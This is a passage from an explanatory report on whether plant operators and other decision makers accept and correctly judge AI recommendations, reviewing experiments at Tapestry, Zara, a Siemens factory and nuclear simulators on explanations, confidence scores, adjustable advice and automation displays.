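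The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the seller to disclose evidence to an injured operator who has a plausible claim, and can presume that the controller was defective if the seller refuses. The directive doesn't cover damage to property that a business uses only for its work, so the company could not use it to claim compensation for the methanol or to decide who inside the company is responsible for it.

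A company can also change who is responsible by stating in writing that operators won't face discipline for leaving an approved controller on within its tested range, or for switching it off in good faith. In the example, the company gains $450 a shift from the controller and can easily afford to lose a batch. But operators will believe the promise only after they have seen the company keep it when a batch went wrong.

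The comparison with interlocks fits best when the company takes responsibility for the controller. Operators accept an interlock they have never inspected partly because nobody asks them to supervise its logic or blames them when it trips wrongly. An AI controller could have the same status if engineers answered for its moves and the operator answered only for following the procedure when it stopped. But many companies will also want the operator to catch the controller's mistakes. The operator then needs some way to recognise a mistake at 02:00, before the laboratory result comes back and the audit begins.

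## Do explanations make people follow recommendations more often?

If operators reject AI controllers because they can't understand them, people in general should follow a system's advice more often when they can see how it works. Researchers have tested this mostly in shops and online. They give some people an explanation or a readable model, give others an opaque model, and count how often each group takes the advice.

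Explanations sometimes make people accept recommendations more often. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people relied more on transparent models when detecting deception and making clinical diagnoses. But in other experiments, including the paper's own, explanations made little difference or reduced acceptance.

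### Stock allocation at Tapestry

The most realistic of these experiments took place at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how the allocators used two models that recommended quantities.

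According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the allocators received a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales for half of the decisions, and the output of a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of data and allowed for promotions and holidays for the other half. Altintas and colleagues report that the machine learning model was a neural network and that the company was switching to it from the weighted average.

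An invented example shows how differently the two models invite criticism. A shop has sold 4, 8 and 12 bags in the past three weeks, and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The recommendation is:

0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 12 = 9.2 bags

An allocator who had planned to send 14 bags can see that the two slower weeks lowered the model's recommendation to nine. If she thinks the bag is only starting to catch on, she will overrule the model. The neural network might also recommend nine, but she would have no step to disagree with.

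When allocators felt demand was very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the neural network than from the weighted average, although the two models performed about equally well. They also made better decisions with the neural network. When they overruled the weighted average, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less.

DeStefano and colleagues looked for the reasons in 31 interviews with ten decision makers, two managers and two developers. They call one reason overconfident troubleshooting. When the readable model gave a surprising recommendation, allocators made up an explanation of how its inputs had led to that recommendation. Because they thought they understood the process better than they did, they decided that the model had left something out and overruled the recommendation.

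The other reason was that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the neural network. Allocators who were unsure what to do took this as a sign that people with the same experience had judged it sound. DeStefano and colleagues call this social proofing.

Social proofing also makes the result harder to interpret, because the two models differed in reputation as well as readability. They used different information, too, so an allocator who knew that the weighted average ignored holidays had a good reason to overrule it before Christmas, even if it did as well as the neural network over the whole year. The experiment does show that staff doing their real jobs will take advice they can't understand, and that they can accept an opaque model's advice more often than a readable one's. Because the models differed in these other ways, it doesn't show that hiding a model's reasoning makes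 people accept it. The Yokkaichi controller had an advantage in reputation similar to the neural network's, since Yokogawa had checked that veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions before it went into service.

### The same advice with and without reasons

Altintas and colleagues avoided these differences by giving everyone advice from the same algorithm. They analysed the choices of 609 online participants, who ran a simulated bread shop and decided how many loaves to order before they knew the day's demand. For 30 rounds, most participants made their own estimate, then saw the AI's recommendation and chose between the two. The groups differed only in what they saw besides the recommendation.

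| What participants saw with the advice | Advice followed | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General information about AI | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| The purpose and abilities of the algorithm | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| Its calculation, step by step | 37.9% | 3.93 |
| Both its purpose and its calculation | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| The AI's total profit beside their own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

(The paper prints 39.9 percent for the step-by-step group, but its separate figures for steady and variable demand average 37.9, which also fits its significance test.)

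People who saw the calculation followed the advice about 7 percentage points less often than those who got only general information, although chance could explain this difference. Those who saw both the purpose and the calculation followed it almost 10 points less often, and chance is a less likely explanation for that gap. Participants' comments suggested that once they could work out the recommendation themselves, they thought they could improve on it. They were usually wrong, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm. This resembles the overconfident troubleshooting at Tapestry, except that here there were no respected colleagues who could also have affected the result.

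Explaining what the algorithm was designed to achieve did no such harm. This explanation gave people no calculation to redo. A plant could also explain to operators the purpose of a neural network, whose calculation would mean little to them anyway.

Explanations can also improve understanding without changing what people do. In four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), described in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its formula was either shown or hidden. The model made the same predictions in every condition.

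People who saw the formula with two facts were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they didn't follow its predictions significantly more closely than people who used an opaque model, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The researchers found much the same when they reduced the prices to typical American levels, and again when they measured how far people changed an earlier estimate. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula with all eight facts strayed furthest from the model's predictions, possibly because they had too much to take in.

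### Showing results instead of reasons

People may care more about whether a system has been right than about how it works. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared the two kinds of information in experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants read about couples who had met through speed dating and predicted how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI:

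Weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) ÷ (AI prediction − first prediction)

Someone who first estimates 40 percent, sees that the AI's estimate is 70 percent and settles on 55 percent has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Some participants also saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions, either overall or for that couple. Some learned after each answer what the couple had decided.

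Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by about 0.09 to 0.15. Only one of those four estimates was statistically significant, although pooling the experiments showed a small gain. The charts did not make people's predictions more accurate. Learning the outcomes improved accuracy in the first experiment, but any gain in the second was too small to distinguish from chance.

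Seeing outcomes can also make people rely on an AI less. In the dating experiments, participants gave the AI's advice less weight after following it had made a prediction worse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found a stronger reaction in a 2015 study, where many people refused to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Their participants had to choose between using only the algorithm's forecasts and only a person's, whereas the dating participants could move their predictions part of the way towards the AI's. An operator who can only switch a controller on or off may therefore react more sharply to a visible mistake than one who can follow some of its advice.

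In the bread shop, people who could compare the AI's profit with their own trusted it more, but they did not follow it significantly more often than people with only general information. Altintas and colleagues recruited this group four months after the others, which makes the comparison a little less secure. When demand varied more, people followed 48 percent of the advice instead of 38 percent, but their trust was one point lower. They may have doubted their own guesses more than the AI's, which would fit the finding from the pasteurisation plant that reliance depends on self-confidence as well as trust.

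Evidence from the fashion retailer Zara suggests that people also need to be able to interpret the results they see. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied software that recommended prices for clearance sales. The software had raised revenue by almost 6 percent in a pilot, but managers often ignored it and cut prices further to get rid of stock, as they had always done. In 2011, Zara began showing them the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect. In 2012, it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that managers in franchise countries followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4 percent.

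Zara made the changes everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used managers in countries where Zara owned the shops as a comparison group, which works only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The software's calculations were as opaque as before, but managers could now tell whether their sales were going well. A plant could try something similar by showing operators a column's steam use per tonne of product beside last year's figure at the same feed rate.

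### Letting people adjust the advice

Giving people a little control over a model's forecasts can make a larger difference than any of the explanations in these experiments. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test. The participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 percent when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

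A second study, of 816 people recruited online, tested how much control people needed. Among those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47 percent chose to use it. The share was 71 percent among those who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent among those who could adjust them by only 2. People with the 2-percentile limit adjusted forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. People who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model. In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

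These gains of 21 to 44 percentage points aren't directly comparable with the bread shop results, since participants decided only once whether to use the model for all 20 forecasts. But the gains didn't require anyone to explain the model's formula. Operators who narrow the limits on an MPC have a similar kind of control. Their adjustment may upset other variables in the plant, however, whereas changing one student's forecast doesn't affect the other 19.

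### From shops to control rooms

Most participants in these experiments were new to the task, while plant operators have years of training. Experts may be harder to persuade. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did. Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when recommendations came with more explanation, but that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

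Experts also have better grounds for rejecting a recommendation. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers watched two AI agents run a simulated sector, with displays that showed which aircraft the agents treated as relevant. The controllers noticed that one agent was treating an aircraft as relevant when it was catching up with another at only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". They may well have found a real weakness, whereas allocators at Tapestry who found fault with the weighted average were often mistaken. If plant operators can also spot real weaknesses, an explanation could lower acceptance and make the plant safer.

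Operators may also object less to a missing explanation than to an unfamiliar way of working. The European MAHALO project gave 35 working air traffic controllers in two countries AI advice on keeping aircraft apart. According to *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, the researchers varied how much the display revealed and whether the advice matched the individual controller's style, the group's average or a calculated optimum. The project reported that controllers responded more positively if their preferred distance between aircraft was closer to the one in the advice.

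Another difference is that a plant operator makes a series of linked decisions. Lee and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, studied a game with this feature, in which people run a virtual kitchen and must reorganise it when the chef leaves. In an earlier experiment with 1,011 players, Bastani and colleagues gave some players an algorithm's tip to let the slow server cook twice, and gave others a tip from previous players to let the server cook once. The algorithm's tip was better. In the last round, 19 percent of those who received it found the best possible solution, compared with under 1 percent of everyone else. But only 24 to 48 percent followed the algorithm's tip, while 83 to 88 percent followed the human one.

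Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of 247 players who had received the algorithm's tip. Many thought it made no sense to give more cooking to the slowest worker. Some tried it once, got a worse result because they hadn't adapted the rest of their plan, and gave up on it. The game resembles the paper machine, where a correct move by the MPC looked like a mistake, much more than predicting apartment prices does. Nobody told the players why the tip worked, so the experiment can't show whether a reason would have persuaded them. But it does suggest that an explanation is most likely to help when a good move looks wrong and works only as part of a longer plan.

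Operators also get less useful feedback than the participants did. Participants could see whether the AI was right even when they ignored it, because a couple's decision about a second date doesn't depend on what anyone predicts. An operator who overrules a controller can't see what its move would have done unless engineers simulate it. In advisory mode, operators therefore learn mostly about the recommendations they accept.

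Online participants risked a small bonus, and Tapestry's allocators risked lost sales, but a bad move in a chemical plant can injure someone. Operators might demand a reason before they take that risk, or they might reject an unfamiliar move however it is explained. We can't tell from these experiments which is more likely.

Nearly all of these studies also concern advice, which people may accept more readily than a system that acts by itself. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), between 45 and 86 percent of participants adopted a pricing algorithm, depending on the round and how the algorithm worked. Adoption was consistently higher when the algorithm only recommended prices than when it set them. Operators may therefore be less willing to let a controller run in closed loop than acceptance rates for advisory systems suggest.

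Comparable field experiments in factories and power stations are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) hired workers for a real job classifying images, but it examined whether they worried about how relying on AI would look to an evaluator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in the control rooms of electricity transmission companies as "still in its infancy". GridOptions, one of the first such tools in use, lets operators choose among several plans for relieving an overloaded grid. It would suit an experiment well because the company could show the reasons for each plan on some shifts and not on others.

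### What the four views can claim

Tapestry's allocators and the bread shop's managers both accepted opaque advice at least as often as advice they could understand. The view that operators need explanations therefore can't rest on a general claim that people refuse advice they don't understand. Supporters of that view can still argue that trained operators need reasons for surprising moves in a hazardous process, since these experiments didn't test that situation.

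The evidence better supports the view that people follow recommendations when the system performs well, especially if they can adjust what it proposes. But a good record increased trust more reliably than it increased use, and Zara's managers ignored their results until they had something to compare them with.

Most of these experiments offer little support for the view that trust should match reliability. The advice was usually better than the participants' own judgment, so following it more often nearly always improved their decisions.

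At Tapestry, allocators accepted a model partly because people they respected had tested it. This gives some support to the case for leaving inspection to engineers and regulators, but the testers were fellow allocators. The air traffic controllers Procter and Rouncefield observed also learned from colleagues on their own watch which tools to trust. A company that wants operators to accept an audit might therefore benefit from including an experienced operator on the audit team.

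## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

An explanation can make people accept more advice without helping them spot the bad advice. Researchers test for this by comparing the decisions of people who receive AI advice with and without explanations.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no support by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants), but better than people who received AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (7,706 participants). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

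These figures are standardised mean differences, which put results from different tasks on one scale:

*d* = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose people with plain AI advice get 70 percent of their decisions right, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A difference of 0.09 standard deviations would raise the average to 70.9 percent, or about one more right decision in 110. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who got explanations would do better about 53 times in 100.

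The real gain may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. In the low-risk studies, explanations improved accuracy by 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The gain was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. The type of explanation made no clear difference, whether it listed the most influential facts, showed similar cases or described what would have changed the AI's answer. These averages also cover only accuracy, which can improve while overreliance gets worse, as in the earlier example of advisory mode.

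All 33 studies used classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed answers, so they are only indirect evidence about control. Whether a controller should cut the steam by 2 percent or by 5 depends on the moves that follow. The result may also take an hour to appear. Explanations could help more here, because good moves more often look wrong, or help less, because the explanations are harder to check. Haag also left out studies in which people saw explanations only after a task, to learn from them. Operators might benefit from going over explanations of a controller's moves at the end of a shift, but this analysis could not detect that.

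### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

At a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, explanations helped far more than Haag's average. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions of 48 factory workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of printed circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. About half the workers saw only the score, while the others also saw a heatmap of the areas the AI flagged as possibly defective.

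The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards workers approved and the share of defective boards they rejected. Someone who approved everything would be right on 86 percent of the boards but have a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. Workers with the score alone reached 88.6 percent, and those with heatmaps reached 96.3 percent. The heatmaps raised the share of defects workers found from 82 to 93 percent and did not slow them down.

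The workers with heatmaps were also better at telling good advice from bad. They followed 98.6 percent of the AI's correct judgments, compared with 93.5 percent in the other group, and overruled 96.9 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 86.4 percent. The second comparison is based on few mistakes, because the AI's error rates imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. Workers with heatmaps therefore caught an average of 4.8 of its mistakes, and the others caught 4.3.

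Checking a heatmap on a circuit board takes little effort. Senoner and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper that both groups had a reference image of a faultless board beside the one they were inspecting. A worker could compare the highlighted spot with the reference and see whether a component was missing. This seems to have required little expertise, because laypeople recruited online improved by 6.3 percentage points on the same task, nearly as much as the factory workers.

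Heatmaps worked differently when the same team tested 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.1 to 83.8 percent, but only because the radiologists accepted more of the AI's right answers. They overruled 57.7 percent of its wrong answers without heatmaps and 50.8 percent with them. That drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement that the factory workers showed. This is probably because a heatmap shows radiologists where to look on an X-ray, but they still have to do the hard part, which is deciding whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

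Some explanations of a controller's moves would resemble the circuit boards. If the screen showed that the AI had cut the reflux because of one thermometer's reading, an operator could compare it with the reading from the thermometer beside it. Other explanations would be more like the X-rays. An operator who read that the AI expected the product to become too pure in three hours would have to predict the column's behaviour to know whether this was true.

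### Explanations that persuade

Only one of the 2026 experiments on reliance used people who operate industrial equipment. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) tested three experienced press-line operators from an automotive plant at a simulated control panel. They dealt with the same four faults on two displays, one that gave only warnings and error codes and one that added causes, signs of the AI's confidence and recommended repairs. Apak reports that the fuller display made the operators' trust more balanced and improved their awareness of the situation, but gives no separate figures for the two displays and did no statistical test. The operators may also have benefited more from the recommended repairs than from the explanations, so the study does little more than justify a larger one.

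The drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows more clearly how explanations can mislead. They recruited 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning, but did not require experience of operating drones. Each person reviewed 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The system's verdict was correct for 14 alerts and wrong for six. One group saw only the verdict. A second could also explore the reasons for it on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot about them. The dashboard and the chatbot drew on the same evidence.

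| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Own mistakes corrected after right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first judgments kept despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |

People with the chatbot were right barely more often than the 70 percent they would have scored by accepting every AI verdict. They rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard, but they almost always abandoned a correct judgment when the AI contradicted it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without looking at the data. Each group had only about 19 people, and the reported tests compare all three groups at once, so the difference between the chatbot and the dashboard is less certain than the difference between either of them and no explanation.

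Spillner and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on overreliance. Their 298 participants, recruited online, imagined working in a student support office and judged which of 15 students would drop out of university. The AI was wrong about four. Its explanations listed the three facts about a student that best fitted its prediction. They may not have helped because such a list gives the reader no hint that the prediction might be wrong.

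Making people decide before they saw the AI's answer did increase overreliance in this experiment. It raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by a factor of about 1.6, although a 2021 experiment had found that the same procedure reduced overreliance. Participants who had already thought about a case seem to have become more open to changing their minds, including when they were right. But they faced no real consequences, and an operator who had to justify a decision to a supervisor might be less willing to change it.

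Explanations might also affect who people think is responsible. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people recruited online whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. About half of the participants saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one about once and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so consulting the AI made them slightly less accurate.

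Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and that people who found it more transparent trusted it more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice. But among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent accepted less wrong advice, so perceived transparency seems to have both helped and hindered people in rejecting wrong advice.

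The evidence that the explanations caused all this is weak. Having an explanation correlated at only about 0.10 with each of trust, responsibility and accepting wrong advice, and in a sample of 200, chance alone often produces correlations of that size. The strong links are between questionnaire answers that participants gave after the task. Someone who had followed the AI may have decided afterwards that it was competent and responsible. If the effect is real, a plant operator might feel that the AI was responsible for a bad move while the company held the operator to account.

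*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, and people did not become measurably worse at overruling wrong advice. But the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because their effect on how often people followed the AI's advice did not clearly depend on whether the advice was right.

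### Confidence scores

A display can also show how likely the AI is to be right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support on a reasoning task that people found very hard. Participants recovered from 37.5 percent of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw its predicted probabilities, compared with 16.2 percent when they saw explanations written by a language model. However, they also agreed with fewer of its right predictions when they saw probabilities (75.8 percent, compared with 84.2 percent). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. Probabilities would therefore suit a task in which following wrong advice does much more harm than missing some right advice.

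A confidence score is calibrated if the AI is right as often as the score implies, for example in 90 percent of the cases where it reports 90 percent confidence. An operator could use such a score directly. Suppose, as in the earlier example of advisory mode, that a right move gains 1 unit, a wrong one loses 10 and a rejected one gains nothing. If *p* is the chance that the move is right, accepting it is worthwhile when:

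*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0

The operator should therefore accept a move only if the AI is more than 91 percent confident. If the AI reports 95 percent confidence but is right only 80 percent of the time, the operator will accept its moves and lose an average of 1.2 units on each.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to good and bad confidence scores. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was correct on half of them. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. When the label matched the advice (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one), the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the label was the wrong way round, the advice raised accuracy by only 2 points.

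This is good evidence that people act on confidence, but weaker evidence that adding confidence scores would help, because every participant saw a mix of suitable and unsuitable labels and none received advice without a label. Participants followed confident advice and doubted hesitant advice, so the result depended on whether the label was right. An operator would probably do the same. Engineers could check a controller's scores against its record in normal running, but the scores might still be far too high during a start-up or after a change to the column, when the operator would need them most.

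### Forced pauses and explanations adapted to trust

Some people need encouragement to follow an AI and others need a reason to doubt it, so the same explanation may not suit both. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant made 30 decisions and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after every one. The doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower.

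The researchers then changed what the AI displayed according to the last trust rating. People saw reasons why the AI might be right if the rating was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong if the rating was above 8. In one test, laypeople answered science questions with help from a real language model, with 30 people in each group. When trust was high, those who saw the adapted explanations accepted 42 percent of the wrong advice that contradicted their first answer, compared with 56 percent in the other group. When trust was low, they rejected 44 percent of the correct advice, compared with 65 percent in the other group.

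Showing supporting explanations every time worked less well and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate. This could help explain why the average effect in Haag's analysis is so small. If an explanation helps people who trust the AI too little and harms those who trust it too much, an experiment that shows it to everyone may find almost no effect.

A pause can help without an explanation. When Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's advice, those people relied on it more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" before the advice appeared did not help. The researchers tested pauses only on the science questions. Their supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

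In advisory mode, a 10-second pause would matter little on a column that takes many minutes to respond. In closed loop, the controller would have to delay its own move, and the operator would have to be watching. Adapting explanations to the operator's trust would be harder still. The participants learned the right answer after every decision, which operators seldom do, and they had to keep reporting their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's interactions with the AI instead, but their methods were poor at detecting when trust was high or low. A plant might do better to show reasons for doubt whenever the controller was outside the conditions engineers had tested, which the plant could detect without asking the operator anything.

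### When checking is easier than solving

People save effort when they accept advice without checking it, and this is often sensible. If a check would catch any mistake, it is worth making when:

cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × loss from following wrong advice

Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and following a wrong one gives the operator an extra hour of work. Checking every recommendation then saves time only if each check takes less than three minutes. An operator who needed 20 minutes to work out the right reflux would do better to accept the advice. An explanation that pointed to a suspect thermometer might cut the check to 30 seconds, which would make it worth doing. An explanation that took ten minutes to check would still take too long, although it might make the advice look more convincing.

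*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested in five studies whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the loss from a wrong answer. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, and reduced it more when they made the AI's mistake more obvious. People also relied less on wrong advice when a right answer earned a larger bonus, as expected if they make this trade-off.

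Research on chatbots fits the same pattern. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Overreliance was lower when answers linked to sources or when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations tended to make a chatbot's right claims about data seem more accurate and its wrong claims seem less accurate. The experiment did not test whether citations changed how people acted. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and likewise concluded that people trust automation too much when its output is hard to verify, and that they do so less when they put more effort into verifying it.

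Fok and Weld argued in 2024, according to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone, because the explanations don't let people verify the AI's answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes that verification is necessary. Information about how accurate an AI usually is, such as a controller's record in past start-ups, can't confirm a particular recommendation, but it can help people make better use of their own knowledge. This objection seems right, and calibrated confidence scores are another example of such information. An explanation can therefore help without being easy to check, though one that is easy to check is probably the most dependable for exposing a particular mistake.

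The condition has good support for problems where the evidence is on the screen and the answer doesn't change while someone checks it, but much weaker support in control rooms. Haag did not compare explanations by how easy they were to check, and the contrast between circuit boards and X-rays involves different people, tasks and AI systems. A direct test would give professional operators the same controller and faults, and vary only how long its reasons took to check.

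## Does showing crews what the automation is doing help them?

Licensed nuclear crews did better in a simulator when their screens showed what the automation of individual components was doing. When one program ran the whole start-up, displays of its activity brought no clear benefit, and the crews noticed fewer problems in the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report the three experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. The experiments come closer to plant control than most studies of advice because professional crews supervised a whole simulated plant.

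The experiments tested displays that showed what the automation was doing, but not necessarily why. If that is enough, operators could supervise some AI controllers without anyone interpreting a neural network, because the DCS already records every command the controller sends.

### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

Human-factors researchers usually use "transparency" to mean seeing into the automation, but engineers also use it for the opposite kind of design. Designers of remote-controlled robot arms, for example, try to make the automation disappear so that operators feel as if they were handling the object directly. Skraaning and colleagues call this seeing through the automation to the task. The Idaho report suggests calling the first meaning "apparency" to avoid confusion.

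Plant operators need to be able to ignore the details of the automation in normal operation and see them when something goes wrong. An operator who enters a temperature setpoint normally thinks about the temperature, not the steam valve that the PID loop is moving. If the valve sticks, the operator needs to see what position the loop is commanding. The Boeing 737 MAX pilots had no such view of the software they were trying to counteract.

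Skraaning and colleagues don't recommend showing operators everything, since too much information can distract them from the process. They found no guidance on when designers should show more and when they should show less. For opaque AI, they suggest a "translucent" design, which would give operators a simplified account of the AI to help them decide whether to rely on it. They knew of no established method for creating such a design.

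### Automation of single components

Two of the three nuclear experiments covered automation that acts on individual parts of the plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) defines the main types. Controllers regulate values such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep values within their operating range, and protections do the same for safety-critical values. Interlocks block unsafe actions, and programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

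*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an experiment in which new displays showed automatic activity beside the component concerned. Crews also had separate pages for monitoring controllers and programs in detail, and verbal and visual messages about what the automation was doing. With this information, they responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more deviations and completed more of their goals, such as the steps of a start-up. They also rated their tasks as less demanding.

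An invented example shows why such a display could help. A level controller keeps a tank steady by letting in 10 tonnes of liquid an hour through a valve that is 50 percent open. The tank begins to leak 4 tonnes an hour, so the controller opens the valve to 70 percent. The level hardly changes, so no level alarm sounds. If the leak grows beyond 10 tonnes an hour, even a fully open valve can't replace the lost liquid, and the level starts to fall. An operator who watches only the level won't learn of the leak until then, but one who also sees the valve's position can notice it much earlier.

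The effect on situation awareness, meaning how well people know what is happening and what is likely to happen next, was less consistent. In the first experiment, the messages identified the failed equipment but not the reason for the failure, and awareness did not improve. In the second, awareness improved when the messages also gave the reason. This is some evidence that reasons help professional crews, although these reasons explained equipment failures, not a controller's decisions. The crews rated their own awareness, so the messages may have increased their confidence more than their knowledge.

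### Automation that ran the start-up

The remaining experiment took place in 2009 at the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway. The automation carried out the procedures that take a nuclear plant from cold start-up to 50 percent reactor power. Slides by Jamieson in *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011) describe its automatic mode. The program carried out one step after another. If it met a problem, such as a fault in the seal steam, it paused and held the plant in its current state until the operator dealt with the problem and pressed "Continue".

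One new display used circles to show the program's status and the activities planned to reach its goal. It also listed the steps of the current activity, with any alarms. A second display gave an overview of the plant, divided into sectors for the parts of the start-up procedure. Without these displays, crews had to work out the plant's state from temperatures, pressures and other process values.

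| Measure | Displays for single components | Displays for the start-up program |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Improved only when messages gave the reason for a failure | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting deviations | Better | Worse |
| Achieving goals | Better | No difference |

Crews with the start-up displays also checked system information less often. But Jamieson reported that the displays increased their trust in the automation, and that operators generally liked the design. They said it gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen. A company that asked only for its operators' opinions would probably have installed the displays.

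### Why the start-up displays did not help

The position of the information may have mattered. Much of the component information appeared beside equipment that crews were already watching, while the start-up program had displays of its own. Suppose an operator checks 30 process readings in turn and spends 10 seconds on each. If a deviation can begin at any time, the average delay before the operator sees it is:

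(number of readings × seconds per check) ÷ (2 × share of checks spent on the process)

The delay averages 150 seconds if all the checks go to the process, and 225 seconds if one in three goes to a separate automation display. The operator makes the same number of checks in both cases and may feel no busier. This would fit the results, in which detection got worse but reported workload stayed the same.

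The crews may also have relied too much on the program for monitoring. They trusted it more and checked less, and because it paused at problems, they had some reason to expect it to alert them. But it did only basic monitoring for deviations, and only when the plant was in a normal state. The displays may therefore have raised the crews' trust more than the program's reliability justified.

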